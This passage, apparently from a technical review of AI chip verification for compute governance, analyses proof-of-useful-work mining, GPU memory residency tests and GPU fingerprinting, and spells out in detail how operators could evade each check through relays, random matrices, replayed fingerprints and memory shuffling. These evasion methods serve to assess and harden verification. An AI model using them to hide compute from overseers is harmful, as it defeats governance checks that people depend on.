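Without the noise, a miner could choose matrices full of zeros and skip the multiplication. Completely random noise would prevent this, but removing it would take two more full multiplications. Komargodski and colleagues therefore build each noise matrix from two thin ones, so that removing it takes little computation. That creates another shortcut, because if A and B are all zeros, the final product is E times F, which also takes little computation. Hashing the intermediate results is meant to prevent this by forcing the miner to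 perform every step. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that no cheater can gain a significant advantage.

If the conjecture holds, multiplying zeros takes as much effort as multiplying real AI data. The proof is then a fair measure of effort, but it contains no information about what the work was for.

Pearl, a cryptocurrency based on cuPOW, launched on April 27, 2026, according to Philpot (2026) of the trade site Hashrate Index. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) tested whether Pearl could tell useful matrix products from random ones. Pearl's checking program requires matrix entries to be whole numbers from −64 to 64, recomputes part of the product and checks the hashes. It does not check where the matrices came from.

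Basu wrote a mining program that used only random matrices. All 20 of its proofs passed a local test at reduced difficulty. A mining pool, in which many miners combine their work and share the rewards, then accepted 44 results at full difficulty. Three came from an Nvidia RTX 3090 and 41 from an AMD MI300X.

The same puzzle ran on an ordinary eight-core processor but took about 2,200 times as long as on the RTX 3090. The MI300X was almost four times as fast as the RTX 3090, so a time limit could exclude only the processor.

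Basu also concludes that the whole network, equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090s drawing 112 megawatts, did no useful AI computation, but the evidence for this is weaker. Basu examined 8,012 workers in a pool with about a fifth of the network's computing power, all of which had hardware capable of running AI models. The most common mining program contained 4,803 text fragments related to mining and none from the common AI software Basu searched for, though Basu acknowledges that developers can remove or disguise such text. The program also used less than 4 gigabytes of GPU memory, too little for most language models. Miners have a reason to leave out the AI work, which Basu estimates would slow mining by 10 to 30%.

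A statistical check on the matrices would not help for long. Basu used kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, to compare uniformly random entries with simulated AI model weights. The random entries had a kurtosis of 1.79 and the simulated weights 3.33, so a simple threshold could separate them. But a miner can draw random numbers from a bell curve instead, with almost no extra effort, and get 2.97. A more refined test might catch that too, but only until miners adapted again.

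Pearl also gives owners a lawful use for idle GPUs. According to Basu, the share of low-cost GPUs in use on the rental marketplace vast.ai rose from 57% to 94% after Pearl's launch and the public release of its main mining software. Mining Pearl would slow a chip's work on a verifier's matrix puzzle much as hidden training would, because mining and training both use the tensor cores.

Basu suggests showing where the matrices came from by having secure hardware attest to it or having model developers sign commitments to their data. Both methods need trusted keys, which compute puzzles were supposed to make unnecessary.

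## A memory test and the problem of remote execution, February 2026

An operator can relay a compute puzzle to any sufficiently fast GPU, because the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. The fourth method in Monfared and colleagues' paper, a residency test, also requires data that the verifier loaded earlier into the GPU's on-device memory. The GPU responds late if the operator has moved that data out of memory.

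The researchers rate the test "high" for resistance to outsourcing. It stops a few spare GPUs from answering in place of hundreds of busy ones, but a remote GPU that already holds a copy of the data can answer almost as quickly as the declared one.

### How the test works

1. The verifier generates a large block of random data and loads it into on-device memory. The GPU returns a hash of the block to confirm that it has arrived.
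2. The verifier waits for a random time, up to two minutes in the experiments, and then sends the GPU a list of fresh random numbers.
3. The GPU uses these numbers to scramble the block. It then runs many copies of Argon2id, the memory-intensive hash function from the first compute puzzle, and each copy mixes data from the block into its calculation.
4. The GPU combines the results into one short code, called a digest, and returns it.
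5. The verifier checks that the digest is correct and arrived in time.

Random data can't be compressed, so the operator has to store the whole block. Each step of Argon2id depends on the previous step's result, so the data it will need can't be determined in advance. The GPU's speed therefore depends mainly on how fast it can read memory.

The verifier checks the digest by repeating the calculation on its own copy of the block. It could instead prepare a stock of challenges and answers beforehand and then delete its copy.

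The researchers choose each waiting time uniformly between zero and two minutes, and they see no practical advantage in other distributions. But a uniform schedule gives the operator a relatively safe period just after each challenge. If a hidden job pushes the block out as soon as one challenge ends and restores it 10 seconds later, the next challenge has an 8% chance of falling within those 10 seconds. Exponentially distributed waiting times with the same one-minute average have no safe period and would raise that chance to 15%. Either schedule would almost certainly catch an operator who does this regularly, since even the uniform one has about a 99% chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts.

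### Results on an H100

Monfared and colleagues recorded 550 response times using a 60-gigabyte block on an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. They kept the block in the GPU's own memory in one condition and forced it into host memory in the other, so the GPU had to read it over PCIe. Reading from host memory took more than 350 milliseconds longer, and the researchers called the two conditions trivial to distinguish. Ordinary network delays seldom vary by that much, so this is good evidence that a verifier can tell from a single response whether a GPU has moved a large block to its host.

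The paper also gives a formula for the expected gap:

ΔT ≈ S / B

S is the block size and B is the link's bandwidth. For a 60-gigabyte block and a link of 64 gigabytes per second, the formula gives about 940 milliseconds, well over twice the reported figure. The real gap should be larger, because links rarely reach their rated speed and small random reads use them inefficiently. Fetching the whole block in 350 milliseconds would require a link of about 170 gigabytes per second.

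"More than 350 milliseconds" may be a cautious lower bound, such as the gap between the slowest response from on-device memory and the fastest from host memory. If it is not, the GPU probably read at most 22 gigabytes of the block over PCIe during the timed part, although the scrambling step should read all of it. The paper does not explain this discrepancy.

The answer matters if an operator moves only part of the block. Freeing 10 gigabytes would add about 160 milliseconds according to the formula, but only about 60 milliseconds if the full gap is 350 milliseconds. A verifier could more easily mistake the smaller delay for network congestion. And if the GPU read the same 22 gigabytes every time, the operator could keep only those and use the rest of the space for hidden work.

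An operator could also move the block to faster memory than the host's, such as that of a neighboring H100 connected by NVLink. NVLink can supply up to 450 gigabytes per second, and at that rate fetching 60 gigabytes would take about 130 milliseconds instead of 940. The researchers mention NVLink but report measurements only for host memory.

### Running a large model beside the block

The researchers then ran the test while language models were using the same H100. TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-7B both fit into the 20 gigabytes that the block leaves free. Qwen2.5-72B takes up 48 gigabytes, so at least 28 gigabytes had to go to host memory. Part of the block moved there, and the GPU answered visibly later than with the smaller models. The researchers show the delay only in a histogram, but it should be between 160 and 440 milliseconds, depending on whether one scales down the measured gap or uses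 the formula.

The test therefore detects a shortage of memory, whatever the cause. A small model can run beside the block without pushing any of it out. Any other program that needed 48 gigabytes would cause the same delay as Qwen2.5-72B.

An operator who wanted to pass would keep the block on the GPU and move part of the model to the host instead. Monfared and colleagues point out that this makes the model much slower, which they consider a deterrent. The GPU has to read essentially all of the model's weights to produce each token. Reading 48 gigabytes from its own memory takes about 16 milliseconds, while fetching 28 of those gigabytes from the host over PCIe takes about 440 milliseconds. A hidden service with a single user would run more than 20 times slower. One with hundreds of simultaneous users would slow down less, because the GPU can produce a token for each of them every time it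 reads the weights.

### The cost of reserving 60 gigabytes

Monfared and colleagues report that the residency test has a negligible effect on power use and the number of tokens a model produces per second. They measured this over 10 minutes, with challenges at random intervals averaging one minute, so the GPU answered only about 10 challenges. If each took less than a second, together they took up less than 2% of the time. The test adds much less overhead than compute puzzles that run continuously.

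But those figures leave out the main drawback, which is that the block takes up three-quarters of the card's memory at all times. The researchers acknowledge that the block is large by design, yet their claim of negligible slowdown can't hold for a model as big as Qwen2.5-72B. By their own account, the model slows down if the block stays on the GPU. To keep the model at full speed, the operator would have to move part of the block off the GPU and would then fail the test.

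An honest operator with a large approved model would face the same choice. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. If a 60-gigabyte block left 20 gigabytes free on each card, the model would need at least seven cards, before counting the memory that holds users' conversations. In the earlier example, a block of that size would therefore be impractical on most of the 600 GPUs that run an approved model, unless the model were small.

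The block would displace nothing on the 400 idle GPUs, but the verifier would have to deliver it. Loading 60 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit connection takes 48 seconds, so filling all 400 GPUs through one such connection would take more than five hours. The verifier could instead send a short seed from which each GPU generates its own block. But the operator could then delete the block and regenerate it for every challenge, unless regenerating it took longer than the time limit.

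### A remote GPU with its own copy

The residency test stops an operator from sending the block to another machine after a challenge arrives, because the transfer would take far too long. But the operator controls the host computer that receives the block and can copy it to a helper GPU before the first challenge. When a challenge comes, the operator forwards the random numbers to the helper and returns its digest. The numbers and the digest are both small, so if the helper is as fast as the declared GPU, the relay adds little more than the round-trip time between the two machines.

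Monfared and colleagues don't state the average response time or its standard deviation in the text. A test that reads the whole 60-gigabyte block from an H100's own memory takes at least about 20 milliseconds. The table compares this minimum with the round-trip time through optical fiber. Its last column assumes that response times have a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds, as in the earlier example of a time limit, and that the verifier accepts 5% false alarms and 5% missed relays.

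| Distance to the helper | Added delay | Share of the 350 ms gap | Share of a 20 ms test | Challenges needed to detect the relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.1 ms | 0.03% | 0.5% | About 9,700 |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 0.3% | 5% | About 100 |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 3% | 50% | 1 |

At one challenge a minute, 9,700 challenges take almost a week and 100 take less than two hours. Those estimates are optimistic because they assume that the verifier knows the honest average to within a fraction of a millisecond and that the delays are independent. A helper in the next rack would add so little delay that averaging could not realistically reveal it.

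A time limit designed to detect the use of host memory would not catch even the most distant helper in the table. If the verifier set the limit halfway between the two conditions, a local GPU would finish with about 175 milliseconds to spare. In that time, a signal could travel over a direct cable to a helper 17,500 kilometers away and back, and the greatest distance between two places on Earth is about 20,000 kilometers.

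A much tighter limit would catch distant helpers of the same speed, but not faster ones. Nvidia's H200 can read its memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second and would save at least 5 milliseconds on a full pass through the block, so it could be 500 kilometers away and still answer on time. An operator could also give each of several helpers a copy of the block and divide the Argon2id calculations among them, because the calculations run independently.

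Shorter tests would leave less time for a relay, as in VIPER. If each challenge required the GPU to read only 0.3 gigabytes, chosen at random, a local GPU would spend about 0.1 milliseconds reading. A helper 100 kilometers away would add a millisecond. But moving the block to host memory would add only about 5 milliseconds instead of several hundred. The verifier would need a clock close to the GPU to measure such small differences, and a helper in the next rack would still pass.

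### What a relay gains the operator

The block does increase the spare hardware that relaying requires. With compute puzzles, 30 spare GPUs could answer staggered challenges for 970 busy ones. In a residency test, a spare GPU needs 60 gigabytes of its own memory for each block. The paper's diagram of the protocol shows the block combined with a hash of an identifier, presumably so that every GPU gets a different block. If so, 30 spare H100s could answer for only 30 others. They could keep additional blocks in host memory, but answers computed from there would be late.

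An operator with enough identical helpers to cover for every busy GPU gains no total capacity by relaying, because it could leave the blocks where they are and run the hidden work on the helpers instead. This may be why Monfared and colleagues call outsourcing to another GPU of the same model acceptable under their threat model, though they don't explain further.

Their position makes sense if the verifier wants to know how much GPU memory is free of hidden work and the operator has no undeclared chips. But it doesn't if the rule concerns particular chips, because a decoy chip of the same model could hold the block.

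Relays also become worthwhile if the helper is cheaper than the declared GPU. An older A100 with 80 gigabytes can also hold the block. It reads memory at about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so a full pass takes about 30 milliseconds instead of the H100's 20, well within a limit set to detect host memory. But it does less than a third as much AI arithmetic as an H100, so an operator could leave the memory test to A100s and train on the H100s. To prevent this, the researchers also check the GPU's model.

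### Recognizing a GPU model by its rounding errors

GPUs store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a GPU keeps only three significant digits after each addition. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the GPU adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) explains that two GPUs may group the terms of a long sum differently and so get slightly different results from the same model and input. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026) states that rounding errors are larger in low-precision formats such as BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models.

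Monfared and colleagues turn these errors into a fingerprint of the GPU model:

1. The GPU runs a fixed input through a series of matrix multiplications. It arranges the work in several ways so that Nvidia's software libraries choose different routines.
2. It records the small deviations in the results and hashes them into a short code, R.
3. It uses R to generate a mask, a stream of random-looking data, and combines the mask with the whole block.
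4. It computes Argon2id over the masked block.

A GPU with different rounding behavior gets a different R and therefore a wrong digest. The fingerprint can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. Doing that would require the individual fingerprints that Tee and Happel proposed a few months later.

An operator can easily get around the check as described. The input is fixed, so R is the same for every challenge. The operator could compute R once on a real H100 and give it to an A100, which could then apply the correct mask. If the verifier required a new input each time, the operator could have an H100 calculate the new R and send it to the A100, which would interrupt the H100's hidden work only briefly. The researchers say that the fingerprint is not "a secure binding."

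The fingerprint also depends on the software. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) groups systems that produce identical results into "equivalence classes." The classes depend on the GPU's architecture, but also on how many inputs it processes at once and the model's number format. *TOPLOC* (2025), a method for checking inference on untrusted machines, notes that different versions of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, can run different routines and so change the results. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such differences to identify a whole system, including the program that serves the model and its method of calculating attention, a central step in language models.

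Monfared and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Alex Schlögl and colleagues as partial support for their claim that each GPU model has a stable signature. According to *The Integer Alibi* (2026), that study found that the choice of algorithm on a GPU can change the output, sometimes even within one platform. The verifier would therefore have to specify the exact software as well as the GPU model, or an ordinary update could make an honest operator's GPU fail.

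A hash makes this problem worse because it allows no tolerance. If one deviation changes slightly, R changes completely. *The Blind Spots of Detection* instead measures how far apart two results are:

d = ‖h_b − h_a‖ / ‖h_a‖

Here h_a and h_b are the lists of numbers that two GPUs produce at the same stage of a model, and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a list. A verifier could accept any d below a limit, so a small change after an update would not cause a failure. But a looser limit would make similar GPUs harder to distinguish.

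Some GPU models may be too similar for the fingerprint to distinguish. The H200 uses the same processor design as the H100, with larger and faster memory, so the two may well round numbers identically. Monfared and colleagues ran their experiments on the T4 and the H100 and report no results on how reliably the fingerprint distinguishes between GPU models. If an H200 can pass as an H100, it would be an especially useful helper, because it would answer sooner and its 141 gigabytes of memory could hold the blocks of two H100s.

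### The "remote execution" experiment

The researchers describe comparing residency tests under two conditions. In one, the GPU accessed the block normally in its own memory. In the other, it had already read through the block before the timed part began, which the researchers call pre-touching. Pre-touching made the answers faster, and the researchers report that they could still clearly tell whether the block was on the GPU. One of the paper's histograms shows residency tests "under remote execution and pre-touch conditions," which might suggest that the researchers tested a relay, but the comparison they describe did not include one.

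Challenges and answers in the experiment traveled over Google's cloud network, so "remote execution" probably means that the verifier contacted the GPU over a network. The paper describes no run in which the declared GPU forwarded a challenge to a second GPU. The experiment supports the claim that a verifier can detect the use of host memory from across a network, but not that it can detect a relay.

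Pre-touching could even help a relay. If the verifier bases the time limit on normal access, an operator who pre-touches the block on the helper gains time for messages to travel the extra distance. The verifier should therefore measure the fastest possible answer, with pre-touching, before setting the limit.

The paper's other statements about outsourcing are also stronger than its evidence. According to an appendix, outsourcing often causes detectable delays or more variable response times, but the researchers did not measure these effects for outsourcing to another GPU.

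The paper is also inconsistent about the matrix puzzle. Its outsourcing resistance is only "medium" in the comparison table but "very high" in the text, which says that the puzzle keeps the work on the declared device because remote clusters can't match the speed of tensor cores. But a remote cluster of H100s has the same tensor cores. The "high" rating for the residency test is reasonable only against helpers that don't already have the block in fast memory.

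### Missing error rates

Monfared and colleagues leave formal time limits and error rates to future work but say that others could estimate the error rates for a specific deployment.

The experiment's 550 measurements give only a rough upper bound on the false-alarm rate. If all 550 had come from honest GPUs and none had exceeded the time limit, the verifier could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.5%. The actual bound is weaker because some measurements came from the host-memory condition. Even a 0.5% rate would produce more than 7,000 false alarms a day across 1,000 GPUs, each challenged once a minute on average. The true rate may be far lower, since few honest answers would be 175 milliseconds late, but the experiment is too small to show this.

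The verifier can't simply repeat a failed challenge, because an operator who has moved the block to host memory can restore it in about a second and pass the next test. Requiring several failures in a row would let through a cheater who reacts quickly. The verifier could count failures over a longer period instead, but it would need to know how often honest GPUs fail.

The test also relies on timing data that the operator could alter. The researchers record both the total response time and the time the GPU spends on the calculation, and use the difference to judge where the block was. Software on the operator's host would report the GPU time, so a remote verifier can rely only on the total, which includes all the network noise.

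Researchers could measure the missing rates with existing hardware. They could give the same block to two H100s and forward challenges from one to the other, first within a rack and then between cities. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 honest answers cause a false alarm, they would need about 30,000 honest answers in a row with no false alarms. At one answer a minute, a single GPU would take about three weeks.

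## Recognizing an individual GPU, May and June 2026

Compute puzzles and residency tests accept answers from any GPU of the right model, and rounding errors can't distinguish between GPUs of the same model. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, researchers with full access to an AI model identified the type of GPU running it with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. But in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) ran the same matrix multiplications on two Nvidia cards of the same model and got bit-identical results. The only difference between the cards was a slight but consistent one in speed.

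A signing key can show which chip answered, as long as it stays inside the chip. Tee and Happel point out that someone who has the chip could extract the key, for example with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features to withstand such attacks.

Two methods published in May and June 2026 instead try to recognize a chip by the small differences that manufacturing leaves in it.

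### A race to a shared counter

Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, showed that a website could recognize a visitor's device by making threads on its GPU race to increase a shared counter. Their program picked the right device out of 500 in 70% of cases. Tee and Happel refined the race and turned it into a challenge:

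1. The verifier sends a seed, a random number that the operator can't predict.
2. The GPU warms up, and then one thread in each of its processor groups enters the race. The seed determines which thread runs and how long it waits before starting.
3. Each thread reads the counter and adds one to it, in a single step that no other thread can interrupt. The number it reads shows when it arrived.
4. The GPU repeats the race over many rounds with different threads and waiting times, and returns all the results.
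5. The verifier compares them with results recorded from the same chip and seed before the chip was sold, and checks the response time.

Suppose that groups A, B and C reach the counter in the order B, A, C. They read 1, 0 and 2. On another chip C may arrive before A, and the three groups read 2, 0 and 1. Tee and Happel measure how far apart two fingerprints are by adding up the differences:

d = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

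Here the distance is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

Without a seed, the operator could record the fingerprint once, move the chip abroad and leave a computer behind to replay the recording. With 4.3 billion possible seeds, recording every answer in advance would take one chip almost 400 years at the experiment's 2.9 seconds per run.

The verifier can use only seeds it has recorded, and should use each one only once. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, one check a day for five years would require about 12 hours of recording per chip. Chips already in use have no such records, so someone would have to inspect them first.

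The verifier also has to keep the records secret, because an operator who stole them could have an ordinary computer return the right fingerprint at the right moment. The method therefore relies on a secret in the verifier's database instead of one in the chip.

### Results on 24 GPUs

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran two seeds ten times on each, 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the record made before sale and the other two as later checks. The record closest to a single later run came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. When they used both later runs and kept the better match, the rate was 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%. In another test, with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

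Guessing would have been right only 4% of the time, so the result is good evidence that GPUs of the same model differ measurably. The test is also larger than the one in *LockedApart*, where Laor and Oren made threads race for a lock on six PCs with identical graphics cards.

The intervals reflect chance variation between repeated runs on these 24 chips. They don't show how well the method would work on other chips. If the single-run error rate held on other chips, a daily check of 1,000 correctly declared GPUs would misidentify about 12 of them. With paired runs, the upper limit of the interval still corresponds to 15 misidentified GPUs a day.

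A location check also differs from the experiment because the verifier already knows which chip should answer and has to decide whether the fingerprint is close enough to that chip's record. The experiment picked the closest of 24 records, which always produces a match, even if the answer came from an unregistered decoy. A working system would therefore need a maximum distance, and Tee and Happel don't report how many genuine chips would exceed it or how many decoys would pass.

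Their 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs, too few to measure how often two chips are nearly alike if such matches are rare. An operator with 1,000 spare H200s could search them for the one most similar to a registered chip. If 1 chip in 500 were similar enough to pass, the operator could expect to find two.

### How a faster run hides distance

A verifier that relies on a key can count the whole response time as travel time. If it did the same with a 2.9-second race, the chip could be up to 290,000 kilometers away. A verifier that times a race therefore has to subtract the time the race should take, and any error in that expected time becomes an error in the estimated distance.

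If an operator shortens the run by a fraction f, the signal can use half of the saved time in each direction:

extra distance = 200 km/ms × (f × 2,900 ms) ÷ 2 = f × 290,000 km

| Reduction in run time | Time saved | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9 ms | 290 km |
| 1% | 29 ms | 2,900 km |
| 7% | 203 ms | 20,300 km |

A 1% reduction in run time would hide a move from Tokyo to Shanghai, and a 7% reduction would hide a move between any two places on Earth. To limit this location error to 100 kilometers, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible run time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03%.

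Tee and Happel therefore require a run time that is stable and that an operator can't shorten. But they report only an approximate run time, with no measure of its variation, and they didn't try to make the program faster. They developed it by trial and error, because Nvidia keeps the details of its chips secret, so a faster version may well exist. If the 2.9 seconds include the warm-up, an operator could keep the GPU warm and skip that step. Overclocking might change the outcome of the race as well as its speed, but nobody has tested that either.

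Shorter exchanges would reduce the margin, as they did in VIPER. If the GPU had to return its results after every 10 milliseconds of racing, a 1% speed-up would save only 0.1 milliseconds per exchange, enough for a signal to travel 10 kilometers and back. The verifier could combine many short races to identify the chip, but this is also untested.

The run time doesn't matter when an inspector has the chip. In the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald describe, embassy staff could install the GPU in their own computer, run a few recorded seeds and find out whether someone has switched the labels. The method seems closer to being useful for this check than for measuring distance over the internet.

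### Maps of memory delay

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), published in June, uses a steadier property of the chip. A GPU's processor groups lie at different distances from the various parts of its memory, so the same read takes longer from some groups than from others. Each group follows a chain of reads in which every result supplies the address of the next, so the reads cannot overlap. The average delays for each group and memory region form a latency map.

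The map of an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, varied by a median of 0.09 clock cycles over six hours at full load. On a B200, a data-center GPU made of two chips in one package, the map showed 148 processor groups split into two sets of 74, one for each chip. Reading across the boundary took 30 cycles (15.5 nanoseconds) longer. An older V100 showed no such division, so a customer who had paid for a B200 and received a V100 could tell the difference.

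The maps also distinguished individual GPUs with 100% accuracy, but those GPUs were different products. Alpay and Başaran (2026) made the harder comparison, between two L40s, in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*. They timed reads from each of the 142 processor groups to 256 places in the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the groups share. Only one group ran at a time, so the others couldn't delay it.

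On the first L40, the delays ranged from 222 to 339 cycles, while repeated measurements typically varied by only 0.006 cycles. The second L40 had almost the same average delay, 277.8 cycles against 277.5, but a different pattern. After correcting for the averages, the differences between corresponding groups had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, about 2,000 times the measurement noise. A classifier distinguished the two GPUs every time.

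Comparing two chips shows that maps can differ, but not how many other chips have similar maps. Alpay and Başaran suggest that the pattern comes partly from manufacturing variation and partly from which processor groups Nvidia has disabled. An L40 uses 142 of the 144 groups on its chip, so there are 10,296 possible pairs of disabled groups. If the disabled pair accounted for most of the pattern, about 300 chips in a fleet of three million would share each pattern.

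### The location result and the operator's data

The same June study that mapped the B200 also checked its location with RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices that volunteers host around the world. In the study, 169 of these probes timed connections to the server containing the GPU. The timings placed the server within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. To establish a distance that short with the 200-kilometer rule, a probe would need an answer within 0.44 milliseconds. Precision depended on having probes nearby, and was 79 kilometers in the densely covered region around the B200 but 298 kilometers for a V100 whose nearest usable probe was farther away.

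This is a good result for locating a server, but the probes only timed connections to open network ports on the host computer, which answered without involving the GPU. A program then combined the network measurements, a summary of the latency map, and hashes of the code and raw data into one file, which the researchers call a certificate, but nothing physical ties the location to the map.

An operator could exploit this gap without falsifying any measurements. A server in the claimed data center would answer the probes and forward the mapping program to a GPU 1,000 kilometers away. The GPU measures memory delays with its own clock, so the distance does not affect the map. The server would then add the results to the certificate, and nothing would arrive late. Tee and Happel's method requires the fingerprint itself to arrive on time, which makes this kind of relay detectable, at least in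 principle.

The operator could also easily forge the timing data, which come from its own machine. The hashes show only that nobody changed the data after the program recorded them. The researchers do not describe a fresh challenge from the verifier, so the operator could submit an old map. They state that the certificate shows that its evidence is consistent, not that the firmware is genuine, and that it is meant for "cooperative hosts." They consider Nvidia's signed attestation stronger where it is available.

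The certificate could help a cloud customer catch a provider who carelessly or cheaply substitutes another GPU. A treaty inspector would need to control the computer that runs the measurement.

### Temperature, age and load

Operators may use a chip for years, at varying temperatures and loads. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that changes in voltage and temperature can flip some bits of a fingerprint taken from a chip's physical variations. As with rounding errors, accepting less exact matches would allow for flipped bits but let more decoys pass.

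Hohentanner and colleagues collected more than two million fingerprints and found that accuracy remained stable under various conditions. This is encouraging for race-based methods, but Tee and Happel have not yet shown that their version still works after transport, restarts, temperature changes or years of wear. They suggest recording each chip under several conditions, which would take longer than the 12 hours of recording in the earlier example.

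Alpay and Başaran tested the L40's map during an hour at full load, when the GPU reached 63 °C. The average delay for each processor group changed by at most 0.08 cycles, but the finer details shifted. They also trained a classifier to recognize which of the 142 groups was running a program. After training on an idle L40, it was right 99.2% of the time when the chip was idle but only 8.5% of the time under load. Retraining it under load raised its accuracy under load to 91.4%.

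Because the averages are stable, the map can identify a chip even when it is busy, but they can't show that a chip is idle. The finer details might reveal a hidden program, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Imitating a registered chip

Stability also makes a latency map easy to copy. The L40's full map contains about 36,000 numbers, which would fit in a small file. If a verifier asked for the delays at randomly chosen points, the operator could look them up and add a little noise. The operator might not even need the whole map, because Alpay and Başaran found that a simple formula predicts most of it:

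L = μ + a + b

Here μ is the average delay, a adjusts for the processor group, and b adjusts for the place in the cache. This formula explains 87% of the variation, and adding one more term raises that to 98%.

A race is harder to copy because each seed changes which threads run and when they start. Tee and Happel's security condition is that an operator can't produce the right fingerprint in time "without live access" to the chip, even with the program and other GPUs' outputs for the same seed. They haven't tested whether this condition holds. An operator who owns the chip could record its fingerprints for thousands of seeds before moving it, then train a model to predict its fingerprints for other seeds.

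Latency maps might make that prediction easier. The winner of a race depends on when each thread starts and how long its request takes to reach the counter. The seed reveals the starting times, and a latency map measures similar delays. If these were enough to predict the order of arrival, an ordinary computer might compute the fingerprint in much less than 2.9 seconds. The operator could then leave that computer at the declared site and move the GPU anywhere. This attack is speculative, but trying it would be more informative than adding more honest GPUs to the sample.

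Tee and Happel propose developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some of them secret until needed, so that the next challenge could still expose an operator who can imitate every known program. The verifier would have to run each program on every chip before sale, without letting the future owner see it.

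## Filling memory to rule out hidden work, late 2025 to mid-2026

The residency test Monfared and colleagues ran leaves a quarter of an H100's memory free and issues a challenge only about once a minute. A research note from December 2025 describes a stricter test, meant to show that a GPU is computing nothing except its answers to the verifier. The verifier fills 99% of the memory with data that takes a long time to regenerate, then repeatedly asks for answers that depend on all of it. The note is a theoretical sketch, and its author had not tried the test on a GPU and thought the note fairly likely to contain major errors.

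### Proving that a GPU computes nothing

In the simplest version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory and asks for it back at the end of the period. At the note's assumed connection speed of 0.1 gigabytes per second, 100 gigabytes would take about 17 minutes to send and another 17 to return. Asking only once also gives the operator time to move the data to a disk, do hidden work and move it back.

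The stricter version needs much less communication:

1. The verifier sends a seed of 100 bits. The GPU expands it with a deliberately slow function into a block of data, the fill, which occupies 99% of its memory.
2. The verifier sends a new random number, also of 100 bits.
3. The GPU expands this number with a fast function into a mask, a string of bits as long as the fill. It counts the positions where both the fill and the mask contain a 1, and returns 0 if the count is even or 1 if it is odd.
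4. The verifier checks the answer and the response time, and keeps sending new numbers as often as the connection allows.

Suppose the fill is 1011 and the mask is 1101. Both have a 1 in the first and last positions, so the count is 2 and the answer is 0.

An operator who has deleted part of the fill has to guess every answer, because the missing bits could change an even count to an odd one. Each guess has a one in two chance of being right, so the chance of guessing 20 answers in a row is about one in a million. The slow function prevents the operator from regenerating the deleted part for each challenge. In the note's design, regenerating it takes at least ten times as long as an honest answer, and the verifier allows only twice as long.

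The note's rounded figures for an H100 are 100 gigabytes of memory, a memory read speed of about 3,200 gigabytes per second, and a disk link of 10 gigabytes per second. If only memory reads took time, an honest answer would take about 32 milliseconds and the limit would be about 63 milliseconds. Within that limit, a cheating operator could fetch only about 0.6 gigabytes from disk, so at least 99.4% of the fill would have to stay in the GPU's memory.

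Other storage is faster, and in the same time the operator could fetch about 4 gigabytes from host memory over PCIe or 28 gigabytes from a neighboring GPU over NVLink. The example also ignores the time it takes to make the mask. SHA-256, the hash function in the note, produces 32 bytes at a time, so each 100-gigabyte mask requires about 3 billion hashes. If those took 0.3 seconds, the limit would rise to 0.6 seconds and the operator could fetch 6 gigabytes even from disk.

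A time limit of twice the honest time also leaves a fast GPU free for up to half of each round. Hidden work could use that time if it fit into the 1% of memory left unfilled, which is enough for a small model but not a large one.

### What the note left open

An operator who keeps part of the fill in host memory can answer without copying it back to the GPU. The host's processor (CPU) can count the matching positions there and send the GPU a single bit for whether the count is odd or even, so the speed of the link hardly matters. By the note's rounded figures, the GPU's general-purpose cores do about 30 times as many operations per second as the CPU. If arithmetic speed were the bottleneck, the CPU could handle about 3% of the fill in the time an honest answer takes, or 6% within the time limit.

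The author called this defense "fairly dicey" and suggested replacing the count with a matrix multiplication. The GPU's tensor cores do about 3,000 times as many operations per second as the CPU, so the CPU could contribute almost nothing to the multiplication.

That would not stop help from another GPU, which has its own tensor cores. The note mentions that a realistic model must include several GPUs and the links between them, but doesn't develop one. The original odd-or-even count would be especially easy to split up, because several GPUs could each hold part of the fill and contribute one bit.

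The method also works only on idle chips. For a GPU running permitted work, the note proposes scrambling the memory and giving the operator a deliberately unreadable program that computes on the scrambled data. The author acknowledges that this would slow the computation enormously.

The author also doubted that software checks were worth using when simpler measures existed. To detect idle chips, the note suggests checking whether a data center is using much power and cooling, or whether the GPUs feel hot.

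### Proofs of secure erasure

Before AI chip verification existed, security researchers developed a way to remove malware from small devices by filling their memory to leave no room for anything else. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier has a device overwrite its memory and show that it has done so. Unlike the checksums in SWATT and Pioneer, this method doesn't require the verifier to know what the memory contained before.

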